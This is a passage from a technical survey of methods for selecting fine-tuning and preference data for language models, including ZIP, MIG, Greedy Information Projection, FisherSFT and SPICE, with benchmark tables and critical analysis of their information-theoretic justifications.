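For SFT, Yin and colleagues drew on a pool of about 300,000 conversations and instructions. They let ZIP choose 10,000 examples, counted the tokens, and gave every other method the same number of tokens. The alternatives included DEITA, the method in which Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model on ChatGPT's ratings. Lengths and times are for the Mistral experiment:

| Selection | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B | Average tokens per example | Selection time |
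|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.85 | 7.16 | 976 | 10 seconds |
| Cluster centres | 6.91 | 7.18 | 970 | 15 hours |
| Highest perplexity | 6.89 | 7.09 | 981 | 8 hours |
| Superfiltering | 6.12 | 6.59 | 1,579 | 14 hours |
| DEITA | 6.82 | 7.11 | 2,048 | 21 hours |
| ZIP | 7.08 | 7.28 | 543 | 4.5 hours |

ChatGPT rated the average quality of every selected set between 3.95 and 4.10 out of 5, so quality was roughly constant, as assumed. Only ZIP and random selection ran without a graphics processor.

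ZIP led random selection by 0.23 and 0.12 points on MT-Bench. These leads could be chance, because MT-Bench has only 160 turns, and Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning the Query Space*, estimated standard errors of 0.16 to 0.21 for their own models' scores on it. The difference in example length could also explain the leads. ZIP's examples were just over half as long as the random ones, so the same number of tokens covered 10,000 examples with ZIP, about 5,600 with random selection and about 2,700 with DEITA. ZIP's first stage probably favours short texts because they have little room for internal repetition. A random sample of short examples would have tested whether compression contributed anything beyond shorter length.

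For preference training, ZIP selected 5,000 pairs from about 60,000 in UltraFeedback, a set of responses rated by a language model. Training used KTO, which learns from responses marked as good or bad. The model scored 7.18 on MT-Bench before training, 7.33 after training on random pairs, 7.30 with the pairs whose chosen responses had the highest ratings, and 7.42 with ZIP's pairs. ZIP's lead over random selection is again small. ZIP also doesn't account for which response was preferred, since swapping the chosen and rejected responses would hardly change the compressed size.

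ZIP did worse than random selection for all three models in a later test on a larger and more mixed pool. In *MIG*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3, which covers mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 52.5% for ZIP and 70.4% for random selection. On the programming test HumanEval, it was 36.0% for ZIP and 51.2% for random selection. Every method selected the same number of examples, so a preference for short ones would have left ZIP with fewer tokens. Mathematics and code also repeat the same formats and phrases, which lowers a compression-based score. Su and colleagues likewise found ZIP worse than random selection in mathematics, although it did well in medicine.

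### What a compressor doesn't detect

ZIP's compressor matches strings rather than meanings. "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the city where the French government sits" have the same answer but share few strings, and a translation of the question might share none, so ZIP would treat them as different material. It would also treat two unrelated problems written in the same template as similar.

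Ordinary compressors search for repeats only within a limited distance, which *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) gives as 32 KB for gzip and 450 KB for bzip2. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that when two texts together exceed this window, compression-based distance rises towards its value for unrelated texts. This matters for ZIP because Yin and colleagues name DEFLATE, the algorithm inside gzip, as an example of a suitable compressor. At roughly four bytes a token, 32 KB holds about 15 of ZIP's selected examples. With DEFLATE, the second stage would therefore compare a candidate with only the last 15 or so examples and miss copies of earlier ones, even though the subset grows to 10,000. A batch of 100 would also overflow the window in the third stage.

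### Information over a graph of labels

To detect overlap in meaning, Chen and colleagues' method, MIG (maximising information gain), replaces the text with labels. A model tags each example with its topics and tasks. For Tulu 3, they used 4,531 different labels. They link any two labels whose embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) have a similarity of at least 0.9. DEITA's trained raters then give each example a quality score.

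Let $v_i$ be a vector with a 1 for each label of example $i$ and a 0 for every other label, and let $s_i$ be its quality score. The value of a subset $D$ is

$$E(D) = \sum_k \varphi\Big(\Big[A\sum_{i\in D} s_i v_i\Big]_k\Big), \qquad \varphi(x)=x^{0.8}.$$

Each example adds its score to its own labels, the matrix $A$ passes part of that score to linked labels, and $\varphi$ makes each further point on the same label add less to the total. Suppose two examples about algebra each score 5 and one about poetry scores 4, with no link between the labels. The first algebra example adds $5^{0.8}=3.62$. A second would add $10^{0.8}-5^{0.8}=2.69$, and the poetry example would add $4^{0.8}=3.03$, so MIG selects the poetry example next. If the poetry example scored only 3, it would add 2.41, and MIG would select the second algebra example instead.

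The second algebra example adds 2.69 even if it is an exact copy of the first. MIG uses only labels and scores, so a duplicate adds as much as a new example with the same labels and score.

At each step, the method should add the example with the largest gain in $E$. To save time, it approximates the gain from the slope of $\varphi$ at each label's current total:

$$\text{gain}(d) \approx \Big[A\,\varphi'\Big(A\sum_{i\in D}s_iv_i\Big)\Big]\cdot s_d v_d.$$

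Chen and colleagues prove that $E$ is submodular, because $\varphi$ rises at a decreasing rate, and cite the 63% guarantee. Strictly, that guarantee applies to greedy selection with exact gains, but the implementation uses approximate gains.

$E(D)$ measures information in a broader sense than Shannon's. It doesn't involve a probability distribution, and multiplying every quality score by ten would multiply $E$ by 6.3, although the examples would be the same. The broader sense is that of *Submodular Mutual Information for Targeted Data Subset Selection* (2021), which calls submodular functions information functions because of their close connection with entropy, and defines a counterpart of mutual information for any of them, $I_f(A;B)=f(A)+f(B)-f(A\cup B)$. MIG takes from information theory the principle that repeated material should add less. Its quality measure comes entirely from outside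 raters, and its diversity measure comes from the tagger and the label embeddings.

### How well did MIG work?

The main experiment selected 50,000 examples from Tulu 3. The figures below give equal weight to the average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning and the average over three benchmarks on which a model judges the answers:

| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
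| Full pool | 53.59 | not reported | 57.74 |
| Random | 51.81 | 48.51 | 57.32 |
| ZIP | 47.44 | 41.37 | 55.87 |
| DEITA | 52.83 | 47.69 | 58.11 |
| QDIT | 53.12 | 48.84 | 58.50 |
| MIG | 55.32 | 51.73 | 59.81 |

MIG beat random selection by 2.5 to 3.5 points. IFD, tested only with Llama, scored 51.08, slightly below random. The most informative comparison is with QDIT, which used the same quality scores but measured diversity by how close each example in the pool is to the nearest selected one. MIG's lead of 1.3 to 2.9 points over QDIT must therefore come from how it handles diversity and combines it with quality.

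For Llama, MIG's gain over the full pool came entirely from the judged benchmarks, where MIG scored 42.99 and the full pool 38.40. On knowledge and reasoning, MIG was about a point behind. On two other pools, MIG again beat every other selection method but scored slightly below the full data. It scored 48.21 against 49.20 with 50,000 of the million examples in OpenHermes 2.5, and 41.80 against 42.19 with 6,000 examples from a pool of 306,000.

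The links between labels account for much of the result. Without them, the score for Llama on Tulu 3 fell from 55.32 to 52.56, below both DEITA and QDIT. The number of labels and the threshold for linking them mattered less, and every reported setting for these two stayed above QDIT. But Chen and colleagues chose the settings using the same benchmarks, so 55.32 is probably somewhat too high. Replacing DEITA's scores with IFD, the number of tags or a constant also gave worse models.

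Once the examples had been tagged and rated, MIG chose 50,000 of them in less than 1% of the time that QDIT or DEITA needed, because it doesn't compare examples with one another.

### The entropy of Gaussian variables

Embeddings offer another way to measure a subset. One can treat similarity between examples as correlation between Gaussian variables, whose entropy has a simple formula. For $n$ variables with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

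$$h = \tfrac12 \log\big((2\pi e)^n \det \Sigma\big).$$

If each example has an embedding of length 1, the dot products between embeddings form a similarity matrix, and its determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span. For two examples with similarity $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$, which is 1 when they are unrelated, 0.19 when $c=0.9$, and 0 when they are duplicates. A larger log-determinant therefore means a more varied subset.

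The log-determinant is submodular, but it can fall when an example is added. *Guarantees of Stochastic Greedy Algorithms for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraint* (2019) requires every eigenvalue of the matrix to be at least 1, which prevents this. Adding the identity matrix to the table of dot products meets that requirement. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) confirms that the 63% guarantee holds when the function never falls.

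### Greedy Information Projection

A log-determinant of embeddings rewards variety regardless of the examples' quality. Dong and colleagues account for quality with a method called Greedy Information Projection (GIP). Each example has an embedding $f_i$ of length 1 and one or more scores. Each kind of score can be thought of as coming from a query vector $q$ in the same space, whose dot product with every $f_i$ equals that example's score. An example scores highly if its embedding points in the direction of $q$.

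Now draw a random vector $Z$ from a standard Gaussian distribution. Let the columns of $Q$ be the query vectors and those of $F_S$ the selected embeddings. The projections $Q^\top Z$ and $F_S^\top Z$ are jointly Gaussian, so their mutual information is the sum of their separate entropies minus the joint entropy. The factors of $2\pi e$ cancel, which leaves

$$I = \tfrac12\log\frac{\det(Q^\top Q)\,\det(F_S^\top F_S)}{\det\Sigma},$$

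where $\Sigma$ is the joint covariance matrix, which holds the dot products among all the query vectors and selected embeddings.

Let $P_S$ be the projection onto the space that the selected embeddings span. The determinant of $\Sigma$ factors into $\det(F_S^\top F_S)\det(Q^\top(I-P_S)Q)$, where the $I$ inside the brackets is the identity matrix. This gives

$$I = \tfrac12\log\frac{\det(Q^\top Q)}{\det(Q^\top(I-P_S)Q)}.$$

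The denominator measures the part of the queries outside the span of the selected examples, so maximising the information means minimising that part. With a single score, the formula becomes $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of $q$'s squared length inside the span.

Minimising a determinant over subsets is hard, so GIP minimises the trace of the same matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace limits how large the determinant can be. A greedy procedure called matching pursuit then keeps a residual $W_j$ for each example, which starts at its score:

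1. Select the example $s$ with the largest $W_j^2$ (summed over the scores, if there are several).
2. For every other example, replace $W_j$ with $W_j-(f_j\cdot f_s)W_s$.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose three examples score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The second duplicates the first, the third is orthogonal to both, and $q$ has length 1. GIP breaks the tie arbitrarily and selects the first, giving $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.64)=0.51$ nats of information. The duplicate's residual is then $0.8-1\times0.8=0$, while the third example's stays at $0.5-0\times0.8=0.5$. GIP therefore selects the third, and the information rises to $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.64-0.25)=1.10$ nats. Selecting by score alone would have added the duplicate and left the information at 0.51 nats.

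Because the rule squares the residuals, it can also select bad examples. Suppose the first choice scored 0.8 and a similar example, with a dot product of 0.9, scored only 0.1. Its residual is $0.1-0.9\times0.8=-0.62$, whose square exceeds that of an unrelated example with a score of 0.5. GIP would select the poor example next, because its low score was so unexpected. This follows from the objective, which is to account for the scores, and low scores need explaining too. (In separate experiments on pretraining data, Dong and colleagues ranked by the signed residual, which avoids the problem.)

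The 63% guarantee doesn't apply either. Let $q=(1,0)$, and let two examples have embeddings $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Alone, they account for 0% and 36% of $q$, but together they account for all of it, so the gain from adding $(0,1)$ rises from 0 to 64 points once the other is in the subset. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) makes a related point, that a guarantee for a log-determinant doesn't carry over to the determinant. Dong and colleagues compared GIP with an exhaustive search on random problems with ten candidates. GIP's subsets averaged at least 87% of the best possible value at every budget, while random subsets averaged 57% at a budget of five.

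### What does the mutual information in GIP measure?

$Z$ is an artificial variable, and Dong and colleagues don't assume that the data are Gaussian, so the mutual information describes the geometry of the embeddings and scores. It doesn't measure how much information an instruction contains about its response, or how much a model would learn from it.

In the fine-tuning experiments, each version of GIP uses a single score. The matrix then has only one entry, so its trace equals its determinant and substituting one for the other changes nothing. The logarithm doesn't change the order of the subsets either, so one could derive the same method without information theory, as a way to approximate a vector with a few others.

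Judgements of quality affect the selection only through the scores. In one version, GIP+MA, GPT-4o rates each example from 0 to 5 for coherence, accuracy, helpfulness and difficulty, and the total is the example's score. The other version, GIP+SC, replaces the rater with the sum of an example's dot products with every example in the pool, so typical examples score higher. The query vector is then the sum of all the embeddings, and GIP searches for a few examples that reproduce the pool's average direction.

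### GIP on Alpaca and GSM8K

Dong and colleagues selected 512 or 1,000 examples from Alpaca and trained three models. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the AlpacaEval figures correct for length. These are the results for 1,000 examples:

| Selection | Qwen3-4B: MT-Bench / BBH / AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 6.69 / 73.2 / 4.88 | 3.64 / 58.4 / 5.77 | 7.74 / 76.7 / 6.91 |
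| Random | 7.59 / 69.4 / 2.62 | 3.66 / 57.4 / 4.71 | 7.98 / 72.3 / 4.99 |
| Longest responses | 7.45 / 73.3 / 2.48 | 3.89 / 55.6 / 2.69 | 8.20 / 75.8 / 4.24 |
| GIP+MA | 7.67 / 74.3 / 3.74 | 3.83 / 57.6 / 6.22 | 7.99 / 80.5 / 5.64 |
| GIP+SC | 7.53 / 74.4 / 3.34 | 3.71 / 57.7 / 4.83 | 8.04 / 79.1 / 7.05 |

In the reported results, GIP matched or beat the full pool in seven of nine cases, but that count takes the best of four GIP results each time (two versions at two budgets). Each version won between four and six cases at a given budget. Random selection won three, all on MT-Bench, so the full pool is a weak baseline there. One reason may be that every model trained for ten passes, which is a lot for a pool with many errors.

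GIP+MA with 1,000 examples beat random selection in all nine cases. The gains were clearest on BBH, at 4.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.2 for Qwen3-8B, while the differences on MT-Bench were within the likely error. Cleaning the pool reduced the benefit of selection, as it did for Superfiltering. In a separate breakdown of MT-Bench results, Mistral scored 0.23 points higher when trained on 512 examples chosen by GIP+SC than when trained on the full pool of original Alpaca data, but only 0.06 higher when the pool was a corrected version.

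On GSM8K, the pool was the benchmark's own training problems. One rival was DSIR, which samples examples whose short word sequences resemble those of a target set. In these tests the target was the evaluation set itself, an advantage that GIP didn't have. LESS, the gradient method of Xia and colleagues, also had target data. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Model (full-pool result) | Budget | Random | DSIR | LESS | GIP+MA | GIP+SC |
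|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (52.5) | 2.5% | 37.8 | 37.1 | 31.8 | 43.0 | 38.9 |
| | 5% | 43.5 | 42.2 | 33.1 | 45.6 | 43.3 |
| | 10% | 45.7 | 42.6 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| | 20% | 46.7 | 42.1 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (82.0) | 2.5% | 78.3 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.4 |
| | 5% | 80.2 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| | 10% | 79.5 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 83.1 | 81.7 |
| | 20% | 81.7 | 83.2 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
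| Qwen3-32B (87.6) | 2.5% | 78.2 | 80.7 | 70.0 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| | 5% | 87.1 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 87.0 |
| | 10% | 85.7 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 87.3 |
| | 20% | 87.3 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 87.6 |

GIP+MA beat random selection in every row, most clearly at the smallest budget. DSIR beat GIP+MA at 5% on both Qwen3 models and tied with it at 20% on Qwen3-8B. DSIR also beat GIP+SC, which has no quality ratings, in seven of the eight Qwen3 comparisons, but lost to it in all four on Mistral. GIP+MA slightly outperformed the full pool at 10% and 20% on both Qwen3 models, but no selection from the pool outperformed the full pool on Mistral.

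Many of these margins are small compared with the standard errors, which range from about 0.9 to 1.4 points. Dong and colleagues tested 20 comparisons against random selection across MT-Bench, BBH and GSM8K. GIP+MA had six significant wins and no significant losses, while GIP+SC had four significant wins and one loss. The ratings therefore seem to help, but most of the differences are too small to establish with one training run each.

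They also ran FisherSFT, which selects examples by how informative they are about the model's parameters, on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B at two budgets. Both versions of GIP beat it in all four comparisons, and random selection beat it at the 2.5% budget. At that budget, Mistral-7B solved 33.9% of the problems with FisherSFT, 37.8% with random selection and 38.9% with GIP+SC. Qwen3-8B solved 76.7%, 78.3% and 80.4%, respectively.

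## How much does a subset tell a model about its parameters?

The methods in the previous section measure overlap between texts, labels or embeddings. One can also treat training examples as measurements for estimating a model's parameters. A good subset then determines those parameters precisely, and Fisher information measures that precision. FisherSFT, which did worse than Greedy Information Projection in the tests above, applies this idea to fine-tuning.

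### From Fisher information to a score for subsets

If a model with parameters $\theta$ gives an outcome $z$ the probability $p_\theta(z)$, its Fisher information is the matrix

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)^\top\big].$$

The gradient inside the brackets measures how the log-probability of the outcome changes with each parameter. The average is over outcomes drawn from the model itself. A small step $\delta$ in the parameters changes the model's predictions by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) explains that a step of a given size therefore shifts the predictions more in a direction with high Fisher information. We can learn a parameter's value from data only if that value affects the predictions.

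In a linear model, Fisher information translates exactly into a fall in entropy. Let each response be $y=\theta\cdot x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let each parameter start with an independent Gaussian distribution of variance 1. Every example then adds the matrix $xx^\top$ to the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. With $F_S=\sum_{S} xx^\top$, the covariance after training on $S$ is $(I+F_S)^{-1}$. The formula for Gaussian entropy then gives the fall in uncertainty about the parameters as

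$$\tfrac12\log\det(I+F_S).$$

Choosing inputs to maximise such a determinant is called D-optimal design in statistics, and it shrinks the volume of the region in which the parameters probably lie. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) extends the formula to other models by approximating the distribution of the parameters with a Gaussian. Papers on data selection usually drop the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the ranking.

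If two examples have identical gradients of length 1, $I+F_S$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the score is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. If the gradients are orthogonal instead, both eigenvalues are 2 and the score is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The trace of $F_S$ is 2 in both cases, and Kirsch and Gal warn that scores based on the trace therefore ignore redundancy.

The second of the identical examples still adds 0.41, compared with 0.69 for an orthogonal one. This makes sense in the linear model, where repeating a measurement averages out some of the noise. But an exact copy in a training pool repeats the response along with any noise in it, so the formula overstates what the copy adds.

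The score depends on a gradient's length as well as its direction. A single gradient of length 3 scores $\ln 10 = 2.30$, more than the two orthogonal gradients together.

### FisherSFT and the last layer

A language model has far too many parameters for anyone to compute this matrix in full. Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *FisherSFT*, consider only the last layer. At each position, this layer receives an embedding $x$ of $d$ numbers that summarises the preceding tokens. It gives each of the $L$ tokens in the vocabulary a score $\theta_\ell\cdot x$ and converts the scores to probabilities $p$. For $n$ selected texts, the Fisher matrix of this layer is

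$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\sum_j \big(\text{diag}(p_{ij}) - p_{ij}p_{ij}^\top\big)\otimes x_{ij}x_{ij}^\top,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the left-hand matrix by the whole right-hand matrix. The left-hand matrix depends on how uncertain the prediction is, and the right-hand one on the context. With $d$ around 1,000 and $L$ above 100,000, the result has more than 100 million rows.

Deb and colleagues replace the left-hand matrix with a constant, a lower limit on its eigenvalues. This leaves a determinant with only $d$ rows, so FisherSFT looks for the subset with the largest

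$$\log\det\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\sum_j x_{ij}x_{ij}^\top\Big).$$

The simplification removes the model's predictions from the score. With two possible tokens, the left-hand matrix is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a 50/50 prediction and 0.0099 for a 99/1 prediction. The exact formula therefore gives the uncertain prediction about 25 times the weight of the confident one, while FisherSFT weights them equally if their embeddings are the same.

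The replacement is also hard to justify as a close approximation. The smallest eigenvalue of the left-hand matrix is always zero, because adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Excluding that direction still leaves a tiny limit when the vocabulary contains very improbable tokens. FisherSFT is therefore better understood as a measure of variety among embeddings than of what the model has yet to learn.

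FisherSFT runs the model over the pool and records the embedding $x_{ij}$ at each token position $j$ of each text $i$. It then selects texts greedily, starting with a matrix $V$ equal to the identity. At each step, it picks the text with the largest gain, which is how much adding the text's matrices $x_{ij}x_{ij}^\top$ to $V$ would raise $\log\det V$, and updates $V$ with those matrices.

Recomputing every text's gain in every round would be slow. Because the objective is submodular, a text's gain cannot rise from one round to the next, so the algorithm skips any text whose old gain is below the best found so far in the current round. It computes the remaining gains in parallel batches and selects the same subset as recomputing every gain would.

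Each extra token can only increase the determinant, so a long text never scores lower than its own opening. When the budget limits the number of texts, the score favours long ones.

Deb and colleagues prove that the largest prediction error on any text in the pool shrinks in proportion to $dL/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof assumes that the embeddings are fixed and only the last layer is trained, but in practice they fine-tune the whole network, which changes the embeddings. The bound is also very loose. For $d=1{,}000$, $L=100{,}000$ and 10,000 selected texts, $dL/\sqrt n$ is a million, even though the proof assumes that every token's score lies between −1 and 1.

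### FisherSFT's own experiments

In simulations with fixed embeddings, FisherSFT needed fewer sentences than the alternatives to reach the same error. In one simulation, which used 20 artificial tokens with random embeddings of 10 numbers each, it needed 1,000 sentences to match the best alternative's maximum error at 2,000. When the embeddings came from real words, it needed 1,500 sentences to match the best alternative's average error at 2,000.

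For a test on real text, Deb and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences from a pool of 10,000 taken from Shakespeare. They compared FisherSFT with random selection, with density sampling (which uses how crowded each sentence's neighbourhood is), and with Ask-LLM, in which a language model judges whether an example is worth training on. The trained models continued 100 phrases, and GPT-4o chose the more fluent Shakespearean text. These are the shares of comparisons that FisherSFT won:

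| Sentences selected | Against random | Against density sampling | Against Ask-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

FisherSFT won more than half of the comparisons in every case. With only 100 phrases, however, a share of up to about 0.60 could be due to chance, and seven of the 18 results fall within that range. The task was also to imitate Shakespeare, which is very different from following instructions.

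### SPICE and conflicting gradients

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, use the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each whole example instead of token embeddings. Their measure of information is $\log\det(I+\alpha F_S)$ with $F_S=\sum_{i\in S} g_ig_i^\top$, where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Adding example $x$ to the subset then gains

$$\Delta_x(S)=\log\big(1+\alpha\, g_x^\top(I+\alpha F_S)^{-1}g_x\big).$$

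For an empty subset, this equals $\log(1+\alpha\|g_x\|^2)$. Chang and colleagues prove that, if the gradients are not too large, the fall from this starting value is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\alpha^2\sum_{y\in S}(g_x\cdot g_y)^2}{1+\alpha\|g_x\|^2}.$$

When the inner products are small, gains fall slowly and greedy selection has a better guarantee than the usual 63%. Chang and colleagues conclude that conflicts between gradients make the gains collapse. They therefore subtract a penalty from the gain of any example whose gradient points against $\bar g_S$, the average gradient of the examples selected so far:

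$$\text{score}(x)=\Delta_x(S)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\cos(g_x,\bar g_S)\big).$$

The theorem doesn't support penalising only opposed gradients. Squaring removes the sign of the inner product, so alignment with the subset reduces a gradient's gain as much as opposition does. In the earlier example, the pair $g$ and $-g$ also scores $\ln 3$. With the paper's usual setting of $\lambda=0.1$, and $g$ already selected, the opposite gradient would score $0.41-0.10=0.31$, while an exact duplicate would still score 0.41.

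The supporting measurements are ambiguous too. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.79 between conflict and marginal gain, but they describe conflict in that test as the cosine with the average gradient, which is high when gradients agree. Greedy selection also doesn't seem to have been failing. Even for the examples with the most conflict, they calculated that it was guaranteed at least 95.5% of the best possible value, and they measured a ratio of 1.000.

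A better argument for the penalty is that training steps along opposite gradients cancel, so the model learns little from either. The Fisher matrix does not capture this cancellation because $gg^\top$ is the same for $g$ and $-g$.

SPICE also takes several shortcuts. It computes gradients with a small proxy model, usually one with 0.5 billion parameters, and selects 12 examples from each group of 120. At intervals, it trains the proxy on the selected examples and then starts a new subset. SPICE never compares near-copies in different groups, so it can select both.

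It saves more computation by keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, but this can hide redundancy even within a group. Two copies of the gradient $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ score $\ln 3$ with the full matrix but $\ln 4$ with only its diagonal, the same as two orthogonal gradients.

### Results and cost of SPICE

Chang and colleagues selected 10% of a pool of 97,495 examples of mathematics, code and general instructions. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks and three runs, and selection times on eight GPUs. "Fisher" is their version of FisherSFT, and DPP (determinantal point process) is a method that favours varied subsets.

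| Training data | Qwen2-7B | LLaMA2-7B | Selection time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 56.4 | 30.8 | none |
| Random | 55.5 | 30.1 | none |
| IFD | 55.4 | 30.0 | 4:32 |
| LESS | 55.2 | 30.2 | 16:22 |
| SelectIT | 55.8 | 30.1 | 25:19 |
| DPP | 57.0 | 30.4 | 23:32 |
| Fisher | 55.9 | 30.3 | 17:01 |
| SPICE | 58.0 | 31.1 | 2:56 |

Fisher selection without the penalty was barely better than random selection. In another table, its score for Qwen2-7B is 55.2, slightly below random selection. SPICE beat random selection by 2.5 points on Qwen2-7B and 1.0 on LLaMA2-7B. About half of its lead on Qwen2-7B comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum length. SPICE scored 38.6 on IFEval, and random selection scored 28.3.

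LLaMA2-7B scored only 0.3 points higher when trained on SPICE's subset than when trained on the full pool (the paper prints this gap as 1.8), and it scored 3.2 points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

SPICE and Fisher chose 64% of the same examples, so the difference in their scores must come mostly from the examples they didn't share. Performance also fell when Chang and colleagues set SPICE's penalty to zero. This is better evidence for the penalty than the comparison with Fisher, because they left the other shortcuts in place.

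Qwen2-7B scored 53.6 before training, 54.2 with 1% of the pool, 56.5 with 5% and 58.0 with 10%. Selecting more than 10% added little. A version that stops when the marginal gain falls to half its initial value selected 26% of the pool, took almost twice as long and scored 58.1.

The proxy should come from the same family as the model to be trained. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen2-7B averaged 66.9 when trained on data selected using Qwen2-0.5B, but 66.1 when the data was selected using the much larger LLaMA2-7B.

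### Is an informative example a useful one?

SPICE can score a wrong response as highly informative because it computes each gradient from the recorded response, while Fisher information averages over the outcomes that the model expects. In the earlier two-token case with a 99-to-1 prediction, the squared size of the gradient is 1.96 for the unlikely token, but its average over the model's predictions is only about 0.02. A response that the model didn't expect can therefore count for nearly 100 times as much as it would under the definition, whether it is a mistake or a correct answer.

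SPICE's penalty filters out a mistaken example only if the example's gradient opposes those already selected, and it can exclude good examples too. SPICE left out a correct explanation of a linked list and a correct line of code for filtering a table, both of which plain Fisher selection chose. Both methods kept the one-word response "Resilient." FisherSFT doesn't use the recorded token's probability, so a mistake doesn't raise an example's score in this way. But a garbled response may still produce unusual embeddings, which raise the determinant FisherSFT uses.

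The approximation is also local. Kirsch and Gal warn that a Gaussian can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the parameter distribution, especially when data are scarce or when several separate sets of parameters fit equally well. Both conditions are plausible when a developer fine-tunes a large network on a small subset. SPICE updates its gradients as the proxy learns, but it still computes them for the proxy's parameters rather than those of the model to be trained.

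Even an exact measure of information could give high scores to examples that are informative about the wrong parameters. Suppose the behaviour a developer wants depends only on a model's first parameter. Under the determinant score, an example with gradient $(0,3)$ scores $\ln 10$, while one with gradient $(1,0)$ scores only $\ln 2$, even though the first example carries no information about the parameter that matters. Kirsch and Gal describe an alternative, expected predictive information gain, which measures what an example would reveal about predictions on chosen test inputs. The developer must have those inputs in advance, and the measure usually isn't submodular, so the guarantee for greedy selection usually doesn't hold.

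A developer may also want to keep some parameters unchanged. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Fisher information to identify the directions on which a model's existing abilities depend, and takes them into account when choosing text for further pretraining.

A score can also ignore the parameters and measure how training on an example changes performance on a target. In *Selecting Informative Contexts Improves Language Model Fine-tuning*, Antonello, Turek and colleagues (2020) define "information gain" as the drop in perplexity on a target set after one training step on an example. This is a measured effect of training, not Shannon's or Fisher's information, and it is negative when the step raises perplexity. Like the gradient influence that LESS estimates, it depends on whether the step improves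 the model's performance on the target.

Measuring this drop for every example would take at least as much computation as training on all of them. Antonello and colleagues therefore measured it for 10,000 short passages and trained a small network to predict it for the rest. Their method, Information Gain Filtration, skips passages with low predicted gains. It relaxes the cut-off after ten batches, because the predictions become outdated as the model changes. The pool mixed books with Reddit comments, and the target was 160 passages from books. GPT-2 reached a median perplexity of 54.0 on book text, compared with 57.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on books alone. All 50 filtered runs had lower perplexity than all 50 ordinary ones.

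The passages with the highest predicted gains were simple dialogue, typical of the novels in the target set, while those with the lowest had complicated sentences and unusual vocabulary. A log-determinant gives higher scores to examples that differ from those already selected, so it could easily select the passages predicted to help least here.

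## Do information scores help to prune labelled preference pairs?

The Fisher and gradient scores above rate an instruction together with its response. A preference pair also has a label for which response is better, and that label may be wrong. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the preference data used for alignment is noisy. Developers can use PVI to look for doubtful labels, because a pair's PVI is negative when the model favours the response the labeller rejected.

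### Dropping labels that a model would not predict

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, computed PVI with T5-base, a small language model, and dropped every pair with a negative score. They then trained Mistral-7B with DPO on the remaining pairs. They used two pools of pairs. In HH-harmless, crowdworkers chose between two replies written by language models. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's scores determine the preferred response.

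| Pool | Pairs used for training | Reward accuracy | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-harmless | All 43,000 | 72.74% | 60.42% |
| | 35,000 without negative PVI | 73.53% | 64.63% |
| | Random 35,000 | 71.40% | 60.72% |
| UltraFeedback | All 61,000 | 72.35% | 55.05% |
| | 34,000 without negative PVI | 71.00% | 55.50% |

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. Reward accuracy makes the same comparison after subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, so it measures what DPO trains.

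On HH-harmless, the filtered pool beat both the full pool and a random subset of the same size. Preference accuracy rose by about 4 points, but reward accuracy rose by only 0.8 points over the full pool and 2.1 over the random subset. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the model trained on the filtered pool was much less likely to invent further turns of a conversation.

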